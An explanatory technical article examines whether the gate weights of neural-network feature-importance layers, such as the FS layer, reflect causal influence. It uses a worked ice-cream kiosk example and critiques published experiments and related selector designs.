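# Feature-importance layers in neural networks, and whether their rankings match causal influence

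## What a feature-importance layer claims to show

A feature-importance layer, or gate layer, sits at the input of a neural network and multiplies each input by its own trainable number. After training, the user sorts these numbers, called gate weights, and reads the order as a ranking of what drives the predictions. Researchers have applied such layers to many kinds of tabular data, from vibration measurements on machine bearings to gene activity in tumours.

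Suppose the owner of an ice-cream kiosk keeps a table with one row for each summer day. Four columns hold the input features: the price of a cone, the hours of sunshine, and the readings of two thermometers, one at the hatch and one on the back wall. A fifth column holds the outcome, the number of cones sold.

A small network for this table might have a hidden layer of three units between the inputs and the prediction. Each unit multiplies the four inputs by its own four numbers, called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple curve, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Another set of weights combines the three units' values into one sales forecast. Without the bend in the curve, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs.

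The weights start at more or less arbitrary values, so the first forecasts are poor. The training loss measures their error, here as the average squared difference between forecast and actual sales. A training algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times.

A gate layer adds four more numbers, one per column. The network multiplies the sunshine figure by the sunshine gate weight before passing it to any hidden unit, and the algorithm trains the gate weights along with the network's other parameters. A gate weight of zero turns every value in its column into zero, so the column cannot affect the output. The ranking is appealing because, if zero means no influence, a larger weight ought to mean more.

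### Built in, or computed afterwards

*Towards Interpretable Deep Learning* (Figueroa Barraza, López Droguett and Martins, 2021) presented one such design, the feature selection (FS) layer, as an alternative to post-hoc methods, which use an outside tool to analyse a model after training. One post-hoc method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory to divide a single prediction among the features, crediting each with its average contribution across many combinations of the others. Another, permutation importance, shuffles one feature's column in the data table and measures how much the model's error grows.

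Figueroa Barraza and colleagues argue for building feature importance into the network because post-hoc methods only approximate the model, so their explanations contain some error and may not match what happens inside it. SHAP also works by disturbing the inputs, which can produce misleading results when the disturbances do not resemble anything in the real process. Its ranking may also change with the dataset used to compute it, whereas gate weights are fixed once training ends.

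The complaint about approximation applies to methods that fit a simpler stand-in model, but less to permutation importance, which queries the trained network itself. Stable scores are convenient, but they can still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against taking claims of inherent interpretability at face value and argues that built-in explanations should pass the same tests as post-hoc ones. Its cautionary example is attention, a mechanism that assigns learned weights to the parts of a text. Researchers had treated those weights as an explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) makes the broader point that many inherently interpretable designs have turned out not to give faithful explanations.

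Researchers also disagree on which methods are built-in and which are post-hoc. *XNNTab* (2025) classifies a network that learns masks over its own input features as post-hoc explanation. Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, add a feature selection layer to a trained network, freeze everything else and train only the layer's gates. "Built in" is best understood as describing where the importance scores come from.

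### Four meanings of importance

Calling a feature "important" can mean at least four things: that it carries information about the outcome, that the model needs it for accuracy, that the model's output responds to it, or that it causes the outcome in the world.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish these meanings by what would make a feature unimportant under each. A feature carries no information about the outcome if the two are statistically independent. It is not needed for prediction if the best achievable error is the same without it. It has no effect on the model's output if changing it never changes the prediction. It has no causal role if setting it to different values in the world does not change the outcome.

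In the kiosk example, suppose the owner tosses a coin each morning to choose between two prices, the two thermometers always agree, and sunshine raises sales only by warming the square. The trained network averages the two thermometer readings, uses the price and ignores the sunshine column.

| Column | Carries information about sales? | Needed for accuracy? | Does the output respond? | Causes sales? |
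|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch thermometer | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hours of sunshine | yes | no | no | yes |
| Price | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The thermometer reading at the hatch rises and falls with ice cream sales, so it carries information about them. Accuracy does not depend on it, because a new network trained without that column would forecast just as well from the thermometer on the back wall. The existing network still responds to the hatch reading, which supplies half of its temperature estimate. But the reading does not cause sales, so holding a lighter under the thermometer would raise the forecast without selling more ice cream. Sunshine does bring customers, yet the network forecasts just as well without it and does not respond to it, because the thermometers already capture the warmth.

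Only the price gets the same answer to all four questions, partly because it was set by a coin toss. Raskutti and colleagues prove that under random assignment, a feature carries information about the outcome if and only if it has a causal effect on it. If the owner had cut the price only on cold days, the relation between price and sales would have included the effect of the weather, and the proof would not apply. Raskutti and colleagues also construct artificial data in which hidden variables drive both the features and the outcome. In these data, six features carry information, improve accuracy and change the prediction without affecting the outcome.

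A feature can also carry no information by itself and still matter in the other ways. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, and people leave each switch up or down at random. The position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is lit, but the two positions together determine it, and flipping either switch changes it. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use the logical form of this example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. They also describe a model that subtracts one input from another, where the two inputs are identical and unrelated to the outcome. On real data the difference is always zero, so it adds no error. Shuffling one column raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so permutation importance flags a feature that is unrelated to the outcome.

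The disagreement appears on ordinary data as well as in those constructed cases. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 features. They then ranked the features by permutation importance and by a method that retrains the model without each feature in turn. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days elapsed were in the top six of both rankings, but in a different order. Neither ranking is wrong, because shuffling a column measures how far the fitted forest relies on it, while retraining measures whether a new forest could do without it. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for such scores, notes that they measure reliance under one particular way of removing a feature, not statistical dependence in general.

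*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proposes as a minimal requirement that a feature counts as important only if removing it makes the model worse. By that rule neither thermometer at the kiosk is important, although removing both would ruin the forecast. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is more permissive. In its example, an outcome depends on two variables in combination, and a third variable merely correlates with one of them. All three score zero when each is judged alone. When each is judged by what it adds to the other two, only the third scores zero. Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, can give the third variable some credit. The paper does not count this as an error, because a correlated substitute is worth knowing about when the full set of measurements is unavailable.

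The permissive view is more useful for gate layers, because nobody picks a definition of importance before training them. Training adjusts the gate weights to make forecasts more accurate.

### Faithfulness, interventions and counterfactuals

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A ranking of features is faithful in a narrower sense if it correctly shows how much the trained model's output depends on each feature. Faithfulness therefore describes a ranking's relation to the model rather than to the world. A ranking that puts the hatch thermometer above sunshine is faithful to the kiosk network, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to sell more ice cream.

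They contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The owner would probably find a list with sunshine at the top more plausible, but it would be false for this network. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

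Jacovi and Goldberg make two qualifications that matter for rankings in particular. They argue that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation simplifies, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and regions of the input. They also point out that explanations which score the parts of an input assume that the parts contribute independently. The staircase switches violate this assumption because the effect of one switch depends on the other, which no pair of separate scores can express.

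How to measure those degrees is still an open question. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) treat faithfulness as a shared but incompletely specified requirement. They show that, for explanations of single predictions, accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One test keeps only the supposedly important features and checks that the prediction holds. Another deletes them and checks that the prediction changes sharply. If the kiosk network used the higher of the two thermometer readings instead of the average, the hatch thermometer would pass the first test but fail the second, because the back-wall thermometer would sustain the prediction without it.

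Both tests are interventions of a sort. To intervene is to set a value deliberately, rather than just record the values that happen to occur, and see what follows. This is easy to do on a network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do it for values inside a network, by replacing one, leaving everything else untouched and letting the computation continue. The same procedure works on inputs. If we type a new figure into the sunshine cell of one row and rerun the kiosk network, the forecast does not change. The input effect is the change in the output when one input takes a new value and the others stay fixed, so the input effect of sunshine is zero.

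An intervention in the world has wider consequences. If the owner shaded the whole square for a day, both thermometers would fall, and so would the network's forecast. The drop in the forecast is the total effect on the prediction. Customers would also stay away, which is the effect on the outcome. Sunshine therefore has an effect on the outcome but no input effect, while the reverse is true of the hatch thermometer.

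A counterfactual is a what-if question about a case that has already happened. On a day when the hatch thermometer read 31 degrees, the forecast was high enough to justify a second delivery. Would it still have been high enough at 25 degrees? *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers use such questions to explain a result, by looking for a minimal change to the case that would alter it. If the search ignores how the features are related in the world, it can propose changes that no one could make, such as a change to a person's age.

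A "causal feature" can be an effect of the outcome as well as a cause. In Moraffah and colleagues' hiring example, a degree from a prestigious university looks important because many successful employees hold one, but the skills behind the degree are what cause their success. Yet the feature selection methods the paper surveys look for the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other causes of those effects, on the grounds that this set is enough for prediction. A count of empty tubs at closing time would therefore qualify as a "causal feature" of cone sales, even though the sales cause the empty tubs.

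### One ranking, or one for each case

A gate layer of the kind described so far applies the same weights to every row, so it produces a single ranking for the whole dataset. SHAP ranks the features separately for each prediction, and averaging the sizes of its scores gives a ranking for the dataset. The individual and dataset rankings can differ for good reason. For example, price might influence customers on mild days and hardly at all in a heatwave, but a dataset ranking gives it only one rank. Averaging predictions can also hide an effect completely. Raskutti and colleagues describe a prediction that is the product of two independent inputs, where the second input averages zero. The average prediction stays the same however much the first input changes, although almost every individual prediction depends on it.

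Some networks generate feature weights for each case and then average them. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in some experiments, one such network could push all its feature weights close to zero and predict through the constant term instead. Anyone reading the weights would have wrongly concluded that no feature had any effect.

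It is harder to say what would count as misreading a gate layer, because its makers have read the weights in several ways. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues describe the weights as showing how relevant each input is within the model, which concerns how the output responds. In the same paper, they introduce the bearing data by noting that some features give more information than others about the state of the machine, and that a feature becomes irrelevant to the network when others supply the same information. They score a ranking by how well the network performs on the top features alone. For an offshore gas plant, they suggest that a highly ranked feature could point to the equipment with the most impact on the carbon dioxide left in the treated gas, which is a causal claim. These readings treat the ranking as an answer to four different questions. One ranking cannot answer all four correctly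 when the answers differ, as they do for the hatch thermometer, so we need to know which question the gate weights answer.

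## How the layer is trained and how a ranking is read from it

The meaning of a gate weight depends on how it was trained. The FS layer of Figueroa Barraza and colleagues is a good example because it adds so little to an ordinary network. Its gate weights lie between 0 and 1, and it has no bias term. Every weight starts at 1/n, where n is the number of features, because the designers assume no prior knowledge of which features matter.

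Anyone rebuilding the layer has to decide how to keep the weights between 0 and 1, which Figueroa Barraza and colleagues do not specify, and how to apply the activation function, a curve like the one in a hidden unit. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues choose this function separately for each dataset, and their general formula for a layer applies it to the product of weight and feature. Suwa and colleagues, in their post-hoc version, apply it to the weight before multiplying.

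### One training step by hand

The kiosk table has four features, so each gate weight starts at 0.25. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the network has a single hidden unit, no constants and no activation function in the gate layer. Inputs and sales are measured in standard deviations from their averages, a common way to put columns on the same scale. On the day in question, the price was well below average (−2), sunshine was a little above average (1), both thermometers read high (2 each), and sales were 1.7.

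| Column | Input | Gate weight | Weight into hidden unit | Contribution | Gradient | New gate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −2 | 0.25 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.270 |
| Hours of sunshine | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.254 |
| Hatch thermometer | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.266 |
| Wall thermometer | 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.258 |

Each contribution is the input times the gate weight times the weight into the hidden unit. The four contributions add up to 1.2. Because this sum is positive, the hidden unit outputs it unchanged, and with an output weight of 1 the forecast is also 1.2. The forecast is 0.5 below actual sales, so the squared error is 0.25.

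The gradient of a gate weight is the rate at which the error changes as that weight grows. By the chain rule it is

2 × (forecast − actual) × output weight × weight into hidden unit × input.

The first two factors multiply to −1 for every column, so the price has a gradient of −1 × (−1.0) × (−2) = −2. A negative gradient means a larger gate weight would reduce the error. The algorithm subtracts the gradient times a small step size, here 0.01, so the price's gate weight rises from 0.25 to 0.27. With the four new gate weights, the forecast for the same day would be about 1.27, slightly closer to 1.7. In real training, the other weights would also change in the same step.

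If we stopped here and sorted, the ranking would be price, hatch thermometer, wall thermometer, sunshine. The two thermometers gave the same reading, but the hatch thermometer ranks higher because the arbitrary starting weights connected it more strongly to the hidden unit. Many more steps on other days will revise this order, but because the two thermometer columns are identical, the data can't determine which should finish higher.

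### What the penalty does

Figueroa Barraza and colleagues add one more term to the training loss:

penalty = λ × |w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ − 1|

The w's are the gate weights, and λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is zero when the gate weights sum to 1 and grows as the sum moves away from 1.

After the step above, the kiosk's gate weights sum to 1.048, so the penalty now pushes them down. With λ at 0.1, the next step takes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 off each of the four. This leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so under plain gradient descent the penalty cannot reorder the features by itself. It fixes the total, so that a weight of 0.4 is two fifths of it, and prevents the weights from all drifting towards 1 or all shrinking towards 0.

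The designers also claim that the penalty ensures interaction between features, avoids equal weights, and leads the network to sparse solutions, in which irrelevant features have a weight of exactly zero. The interaction is competition for a fixed total, which is different from two features acting jointly, as the staircase switches do. The claim about equal weights fails at the start of training, when every weight is 1/n, so the weights sum to 1 and the penalty is zero.

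The case for sparsity rests on the resemblance between the FS layer's penalty and L1 regularization, a standard penalty equal to λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. L1 regularization pulls every weight towards zero throughout training, so a weight stays above zero in size only if its feature reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. The FS layer's penalty stops pulling once the sum reaches 1. Four weights of 0.25 therefore incur no penalty, the same as one weight of 1 with three zeros. One weight of 0.5 with three zeros is sparse but is still penalized, because its sum is below 1.

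A better argument for the claim starts from the prediction error. Reducing that error tends to raise the gate weights of useful features, which lifts the sum above 1. The penalty then pushes all the weights down, and the weight of a feature that doesn't help reduce the error can fall to zero while the others stay roughly the same. The lasso, a regression method that caps the total size of its coefficients, often sets some of them to zero in roughly this way. But the lasso's cap restricts what the model can express. In a network, the next layer can multiply a feature by ten after its gate has divided it by ten, so useful features have no lasting need for gate weights that lift the sum above 1.

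The settings in the experiments make the penalty an even less likely source of sparsity. On the bearing data, where the FS layer did best, λ was 0.000001. At the learning rate used there, 0.001, plain gradient descent would need ten million steps to bring a gate weight from 0.01 to zero through the penalty alone. Optimizers that rescale each gradient could do this in fewer steps. On the turbofan datasets, λ was 0.00001 and 0.001. On the gas plant data it was 20,000, although the text gives a range of 0 to 1. The units may explain this value, since squared errors in parts per million can be very large.

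Figueroa Barraza, the first author, later put the claim more cautiously in his doctoral thesis, *Frameworks for Interpretability of Deep Learning-Based Prognostics and Health Management* (2023). He repeats the original wording when he introduces the layer, but when he discusses the bearing results, he writes only that "it is believed" that the penalty encourages the sparse behaviour. He also points out that an L1 distance term does not guarantee sparsity, since many small changes can add up to the same distance as one large change. The same reasoning applies to gate weights with a fixed sum.

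Low gate weights may have simpler causes. With 100 features, each weight starts at 0.01, so a feature whose weight never increases during training will look negligible next to those whose weights grew. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues don't report how many weights reached zero, and say only that the redundant bearing features had low weights. In their own version, Suwa and colleagues replaced the penalty with ordinary L1 regularization to promote sparsity. *Feature Selection Based on Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* (2020) takes a stricter approach, with a differently built layer in the same position. It imposes conditions on the layer's weights and activation values, and proves that under them each unit selects exactly one input.

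### How the designers score a ranking

To score a ranking, Figueroa Barraza and colleagues test the network on new data with only the highest-ranked feature available, then with the top two, and so on until all the features are included. Throughout these tests, the network keeps the weights it learned when trained on all the features.

Reported performance is relative to an otherwise identical network without the FS layer, tested on all the features. A value above 1 means the model being evaluated performed better than this plain network. For regression tasks, the value is the plain network's error divided by the evaluated model's error, so higher is still better.

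The ranking quality score, or RQS, condenses the resulting curve into one number:

RQS = 2 × [1·PM(1) + 2·PM(2) + … + N·PM(N)] / [maxPM × N(N + 1)]

PM(n) is the performance on the top n features, N is the number of features, and maxPM is the best performance on the curve. The denominator is what the sum would be if the network reached its best performance with the first feature and stayed there, so the highest possible score is 1. Because the formula divides by maxPM, a poor model can have a high RQS, so the designers advise reading the score together with the model's performance.

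The factor n gives larger subsets more weight. With ten features, the factors add up to 55, so performance on the top feature alone counts for 1/55 of the score and performance on all ten counts for 10/55. The five smallest subsets together count for 15/55, or 27%.

Suppose one ranking of ten features reaches 90% of peak performance with its first feature and stays there until the tenth brings it to 100%, for an RQS of 0.918. Another stays at 20% through its first three features and reaches 100% with the fourth, for an RQS of 0.913. The scores are almost equal, but someone looking for the single most important feature would much prefer the first ranking.

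The order within a group matters even less. Performance on the top four features depends only on which four they are, so swapping the first and second features changes only PM(1). RQS is therefore useful for deciding how many sensors to keep, which is what the designers intend it for, but it is a weak check on the order of the leading features.

### Results on four datasets

The experiments use machine and process data, and all the networks have two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues compare the FS layer's ranking with five others. Mutual information measures how much each feature, taken alone, reveals about the outcome. ReliefF scores how well a feature separates a case from its nearest neighbours in other classes, and its variant RReliefF does the equivalent for regression. The third ranking comes from a random forest, and the other two come from versions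 of AFS, a network that computes feature weights with an attention mechanism.

| Dataset | Features | Needed for 95% of peak, FS layer | Needed for 95% of peak, rivals | RQS, FS layer | RQS, rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 100 | 29 | 63 to 92 | 0.975 | 0.713 to 0.863 |
| Turbofans FD001 | 14 | 9 | 10 to 14 | 0.922 | 0.679 to 0.873 |
| Turbofans FD004 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0.175 | 0.152 to 0.173 |
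| Gas plant | 10 | 8 | 8 to 10 | 0.776 | 0.413 to 0.758 |

The bearing data come from Case Western Reserve University, where experimenters cut small faults into the balls and rings of a motor's bearings and recorded the vibrations. The network has to tell 12 conditions apart, one healthy and 11 faulty, from 100 summary measures of the signal. Of the 8,887 samples, 883 are for testing. The FS layer's network scores highest with its top 44 features, reaching 1.0014 times the plain network's score, a gain the layer's designers call inconclusive.

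So few features are enough largely because many of the 100 are redundant. They include the signal's mean, variance and root mean square, for example, and any two of these determine the third apart from a sign. The 71 features below the top 29 may therefore carry plenty of information about the fault, and a different 29 might have done as well. The high RQS is also little evidence that the order near the top is right, because with 100 features, the subsets of 28 or fewer account for only 8% of the score.

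Another weakness is that the comparison with other ranking methods uses two different networks. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues score the FS layer's ranking on the network that produced it, but they score the mutual information, ReliefF and random forest rankings on a separate network without the layer. Training may have made the network with the layer rely less on the features it ranks low, in which case masking them would hurt its performance less. The gap between 29 features and 63 could reflect a better ranking, a network less affected by masking, or both. Masking features in the same network, following each ranking in turn, would have separated the two explanations.

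NASA's turbofan datasets simulate jet engines wearing out, and the task is to predict how much longer each engine will run. One of them, FD001, has a single operating condition and one type of fault. On FD001, the FS layer ranks the ratio of fuel flow to compressor outlet pressure first, while RReliefF ranks it seventh and one version of AFS ranks it last. The FS layer ranks physical core speed second and corrected core speed seventh, while RReliefF and both versions of AFS rank corrected core speed first. Corrected speed is physical speed adjusted for air temperature, so under a single operating condition the two should carry much the same information, and once a network uses one, adding the other should improve its predictions less.

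The FS layer has the best RQS on FD001, but both AFS networks predict better with all 14 features, with relative performance of 1.05 and 1.04 against the FS layer's peak of 1.01. The rankings differ on the top feature even though all the networks predict about equally well, so we cannot tell from prediction quality which order is right, or even whether one order is right for all of them.

FD004 has six operating conditions and two types of fault, and none of the rankings works on it. Performance stays very low until the last feature is added back. A 14-feature network with no predictive power until then would have an RQS of 14/105, or 0.133, and the six actual scores are only slightly higher. The FS layer's score of 0.175 implies that its relative performance on the smaller subsets averaged about 0.05, which corresponds to errors roughly twenty times those of the plain network.

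Figueroa Barraza and colleagues infer from this that each feature contributes almost nothing individually. They suggest that importance may change with the operating condition and the type of fault, so that no single ranking would fit the whole dataset. The suggestion is reasonable, but the inference seems wrong for this network. Removing the feature with the lowest gate weight ruined the predictions, so the network depended heavily on the feature ranked last.

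### Why the temperature difference came last

At the offshore gas plant, a liquid containing amines absorbs carbon dioxide from natural gas. The network predicts how much carbon dioxide remains in the treated gas from ten measurements, using 5,915 records taken 20 minutes apart. With the FS layer, relative performance reaches 1.198 on all ten features, by far the largest gain in the four experiments. The designers split the records at random, so many test records have close neighbours in the training data, which probably makes the test easier than predicting a future month. The FS layer's ranking scores only slightly higher than mutual information's (0.776 against 0.758), and both need eight features to reach 95% of their peak.

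The temperature of the amine at the reboiler, where the plant heats the liquid to drive the carbon dioxide back out, ranks second. The temperature of the untreated gas, the temperature of the amine entering the contactor, and the pressure in the contactor also rank high. The designers find this coherent because the carbon dioxide is removed from the gas in the contactor. The ranking is therefore plausible to someone who knows the plant, but this does not establish that the network relies on these measurements in this order.

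The temperature difference between the gas and the amine ranks last. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues explain that the network can calculate it from two other inputs. If the gas is at 40 degrees and the amine at 46, a hidden unit with a weight of 1 for the gas and −1 for the amine obtains −6 without using the difference column. If the two inputs have different gate weights, the weights into the hidden unit can compensate.

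The explanation is sound, and it means that a column's low gate weight is little evidence that the quantity it measures is unimportant. The network may depend strongly on the temperature difference while ignoring the column that records it. But the explanation doesn't settle why this column ranks last. The gas temperature, the amine temperature and their difference can each be worked out from the other two, so any of the three columns could have been the redundant one.

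### What the experiments tested

All four experiments measure predictive sufficiency, which is whether the top-ranked features are enough for accurate predictions. This is a sensible test for an engineer who wants to monitor fewer sensors. It comes closest to showing which features the model needs for accuracy, although a strict answer would require training a new network on only the top-ranked features.

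Masking is a crude intervention because it removes features in groups and records only the loss of accuracy. Only one step masks a single feature, and that feature is the lowest-ranked one. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues never measure the input effect of any feature, and no one changed a temperature at the gas plant to see whether the carbon dioxide level changed as the ranking suggested. They also report a single result per dataset for each method and do not measure how much the ranking would vary if they retrained the network.

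They state a different limitation, which is that the layer shows how important each feature is within the model but does not explain how features interact to produce a single prediction. They propose adding other kinds of explanation, such as counterfactuals. In his thesis, Figueroa Barraza says the main drawback of importance scores in general is that they show little about how a model generates its output, which leaves the definition of importance ambiguous.

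## Other designs, from dropout rates to selectors that choose for each case

The FS layer makes features compete by penalizing gate weights when their sum differs from 1. Other designs penalize each feature the network uses, fix the number of features in advance, or add a second network that selects features separately for each row of the table. Depending on the design, the user ranks features by a weight, a probability, a penalty setting or a slope.

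### Weights with a charge on their size

The closest relative of the FS layer is Deep Feature Selection, from 2016. *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* (Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg, 2017) describes it as an extra layer with one connection per input. Every connection weight starts at 1, and the training loss includes an L1 penalty on the weights. After training, the user sorts the weights by absolute value.

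These weights aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1, so a weight can grow large in either direction and amplify its input, and the rest of the network then has to compensate. Chang and colleagues also point out that, in principle, one should rank features by raising the penalty step by step and recording the order in which the weights reach zero. That would take hundreds of penalty settings, so in their own comparison they sort the weights by final size, as the designers did. Wojtas and Chen (2020), in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, make the more basic objection that reading importance from shrunken weights comes from penalized linear models such as the lasso, and they argue that it has a theoretical justification only in those models.

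Varma (2020), in *Embedded Methods for Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, tested how much the penalty matters. This design also starts every weight at 1, but it selects features by pruning, which means setting the smallest weights to zero and training again. The data were smartphone movement readings, spoken letters and handwritten digits. Adding an L1 penalty replaced about a fifth of the features in the top tenth, but changed the accuracy of a network trained on that top tenth by at most 1.4 percentage points. Varma concludes that the penalty adds little for selecting informative features, which seems fair. The turnover is more worrying for anyone who reads the list as a ranking, although some of it may come from chance differences between training runs.

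CancelOut, a layer from 2019, gives each feature a trainable number and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the feature by the result, which serves as the feature's weight. The loss includes an L1 penalty and a term that rewards variance among the weights. The variance term spreads the weights out, which makes them easier to sort, but it does so whether or not the features differ in usefulness. It would favour different weights for the kiosk's two thermometers even though their columns are identical.

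In LassoNet, from 2021, the next layer cannot simply make up for a small weight at the input, as it can behind the FS layer. The design gives each feature a skip connection, a single weight θ that carries the feature straight to the output, and limits the same feature's weights into the hidden layer:

largest |weight from feature j into the hidden layer| ≤ M × |θⱼ|

The user sets M, and an L1 penalty applies to the skip weights θ. If M is 10 and sunshine has a skip weight of 0.03, no weight from sunshine into a hidden unit can exceed 0.3 in size. When the skip weight reaches zero, the hidden-layer weights must too, and the feature leaves the network. LassoNet raises the penalty gradually and ranks a feature higher the longer it stays in the network, so it produces the ordering that Chang and colleagues found too laborious for Deep Feature Selection. This design puts features that act only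 jointly, like the two staircase switches, at a disadvantage. They don't need a direct path to the output, but each must keep a nonzero skip weight, which is penalized, to enter the hidden layer.

### Gates that open and close at random

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero at each step. Chang and colleagues apply it to the inputs and make the probabilities trainable. They take a trained network, place a gate in front of each feature, and adjust only the gates' probabilities so as to minimize

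prediction loss + λ × number of open gates

Each feature j has its own θⱼ, the probability that its gate is open. The expected number of open gates is the sum of the θ's. All of them start at 0.5, so the kiosk's four features would cost 2λ on average at the start. A gate ends up mostly open only if closing it would raise the prediction loss by more than λ. The user sorts the θ's from highest to lowest. (Chang and colleagues call θ a dropout rate and say that important features have low rates, but in their formulas θ is the probability of keeping the feature.)

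A gate that is either fully open or fully closed is a problem for gradient descent, because a slight change in θ usually leaves the gate as it was. Chang and colleagues therefore use a relaxed gate, which can take any value between 0 and 1 but stays close to the ends:

z = sigmoid( [log(θ/(1 − θ)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / t )

Here u is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each draw, and t is the temperature, a setting fixed at 0.1. When θ is 0.5, a draw of 0.6 gives a gate value of 0.98 and a draw of 0.3 gives 0.0002. When θ is 0.9, the same draw of 0.3 opens the gate almost completely, and only draws below 0.1 leave it less than half open. A small change in θ now always changes z a little, so the algorithm can follow a gradient.

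Because the network stays fixed, the result describes that particular network. The kiosk network averages its two thermometers, so closing either gate removes half of its temperature estimate, and both should get a high θ. The result can differ when the gates and the network train together, since the network can then learn to rely entirely on one thermometer, and the other gate can close.

Stochastic gates, a design from 2020, train the two together. Peng, Fang and Li (2023), in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*, describe the method as a probabilistic relaxation of a penalty on the number of features. Each gate has a trainable centre μ. At every step, training adds random noise with a bell-shaped distribution to μ and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

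z = μ + noise, raised to 0 if negative and lowered to 1 if above 1

The penalty is λ times the expected number of gates above zero. Each gate contributes its probability of being above zero after the noise is added, which is Φ(μ/σ), where σ is the spread of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.5, a gate centred on 0.5 is above zero 84% of the time, and one centred on −0.5 is above zero 16% of the time. After training, the user drops the noise and sorts the gate values. Unimportant features can reach exactly zero, which the FS layer's penalty doesn't ensure, so the values separate the features the network uses from the rest. Gate values are also capped at 1, so all features whose centres are above 1 are tied.

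Concrete selectors fix the number of features instead of penalizing each one used. The user chooses this number, k, and the layer has k units, each of which starts as a random blend of all the inputs. As the temperature falls during training, each blend narrows until the unit passes on a single feature. *Feature Selection Based on Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* reaches a similar result by constraining the weights. The result is a set of features with no natural order, and two units can select the same feature.

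### A network that predicts which subsets work

Wojtas and Chen's method uses no gate weights. The user sets s, the number of features to keep, and trains two networks, an operator and a selector, in alternation. The operator makes predictions from rows in which a mask of ones and zeros has blanked out all but s features. The selector receives only the mask and learns to predict the operator's average loss under it.

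There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features out of 100, so the procedure can try only a tiny share of the masks. It begins with random ones. Once the operator's loss differs consistently from mask to mask, the selector learns from the results and helps propose new masks. To find a promising one, the procedure starts from a mask with every entry at one half and calculates the gradient of the selector's output with respect to each entry. It keeps the s features with the largest gradients, then tries swapping features in the set for features outside it. It also keeps trying some random masks throughout, so that the search doesn't settle too early. For the final ranking, Wojtas and Chen sort the chosen features by their gradients at the final mask.

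The sorted number therefore comes from one network's estimate of how well another network would do. It is a slope, so it describes the effect of a slight change in a mask entry, but the operator trains only on entries of 0 and 1. Features outside the chosen set get no rank. If the kiosk owner set s to 2, price and the hatch thermometer would predict as well as price and the wall thermometer. The search could select either pair, and the ranking would omit the other thermometer.

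Attention modules calculate feature weights from the data instead of storing them. AFS, which was compared with the FS layer on the bearing and turbofan data, first condenses the inputs with one layer. A small network for each feature then produces one score for keeping the feature and another for dropping it. A softmax converts the two scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the share for keeping the feature is its attention weight. Averaging these weights over many rows gives each feature one number for ranking. Since every feature has its own pair of scores, all the attention weights could be high at once.

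*Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks* (Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues, 2020) applies one softmax across all the features, so one feature's attention can rise only if another's falls. The paper describes three ways to rank features from the same trained network. The first averages the attention weights over all rows, and the second averages them over only the rows that the network classified correctly. The third uses no data, only the diagonal of the attention layer's weight matrix, where each entry connects a feature with itself. The off-diagonal entries also affect how much attention a feature receives in a given row, so the third ranking can differ from the other two. Škrlj and colleagues prefer it because it doesn't depend on how one averages, though this doesn't show that it describes the network better.

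### Selectors that choose for each row

Price may matter less to the kiosk's customers in a heatwave, so a ranking for each day can be more informative than one for the whole summer. Several designs attempt this with a selector, which receives the full row and outputs a mask, and a predictor, which receives only the features the mask keeps. The two train together on the same objective, predicting well from few features.

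*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) compares two well-known examples, L2X and INVASE. In L2X, the user limits every row to at most k features. The selector draws k times from a relaxed distribution over the features, and a feature passes if any of the draws picks it. INVASE gives each feature its own probability of passing and adds a penalty λ for each one that passes, so the number of features can vary from row to row. Its gates are fully on or off during training, which rules out ordinary gradients, so it uses a reinforcement learning method that makes masks more probable when they lead to good predictions.

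INVASE opens each gate independently. If the gates for the kiosk's two thermometers were each open half the time, the predictor would get no temperature reading in a quarter of the draws. Peng and colleagues link the random draws through a trainable table of correlations, so one thermometer's gate could open whenever the other's closes.

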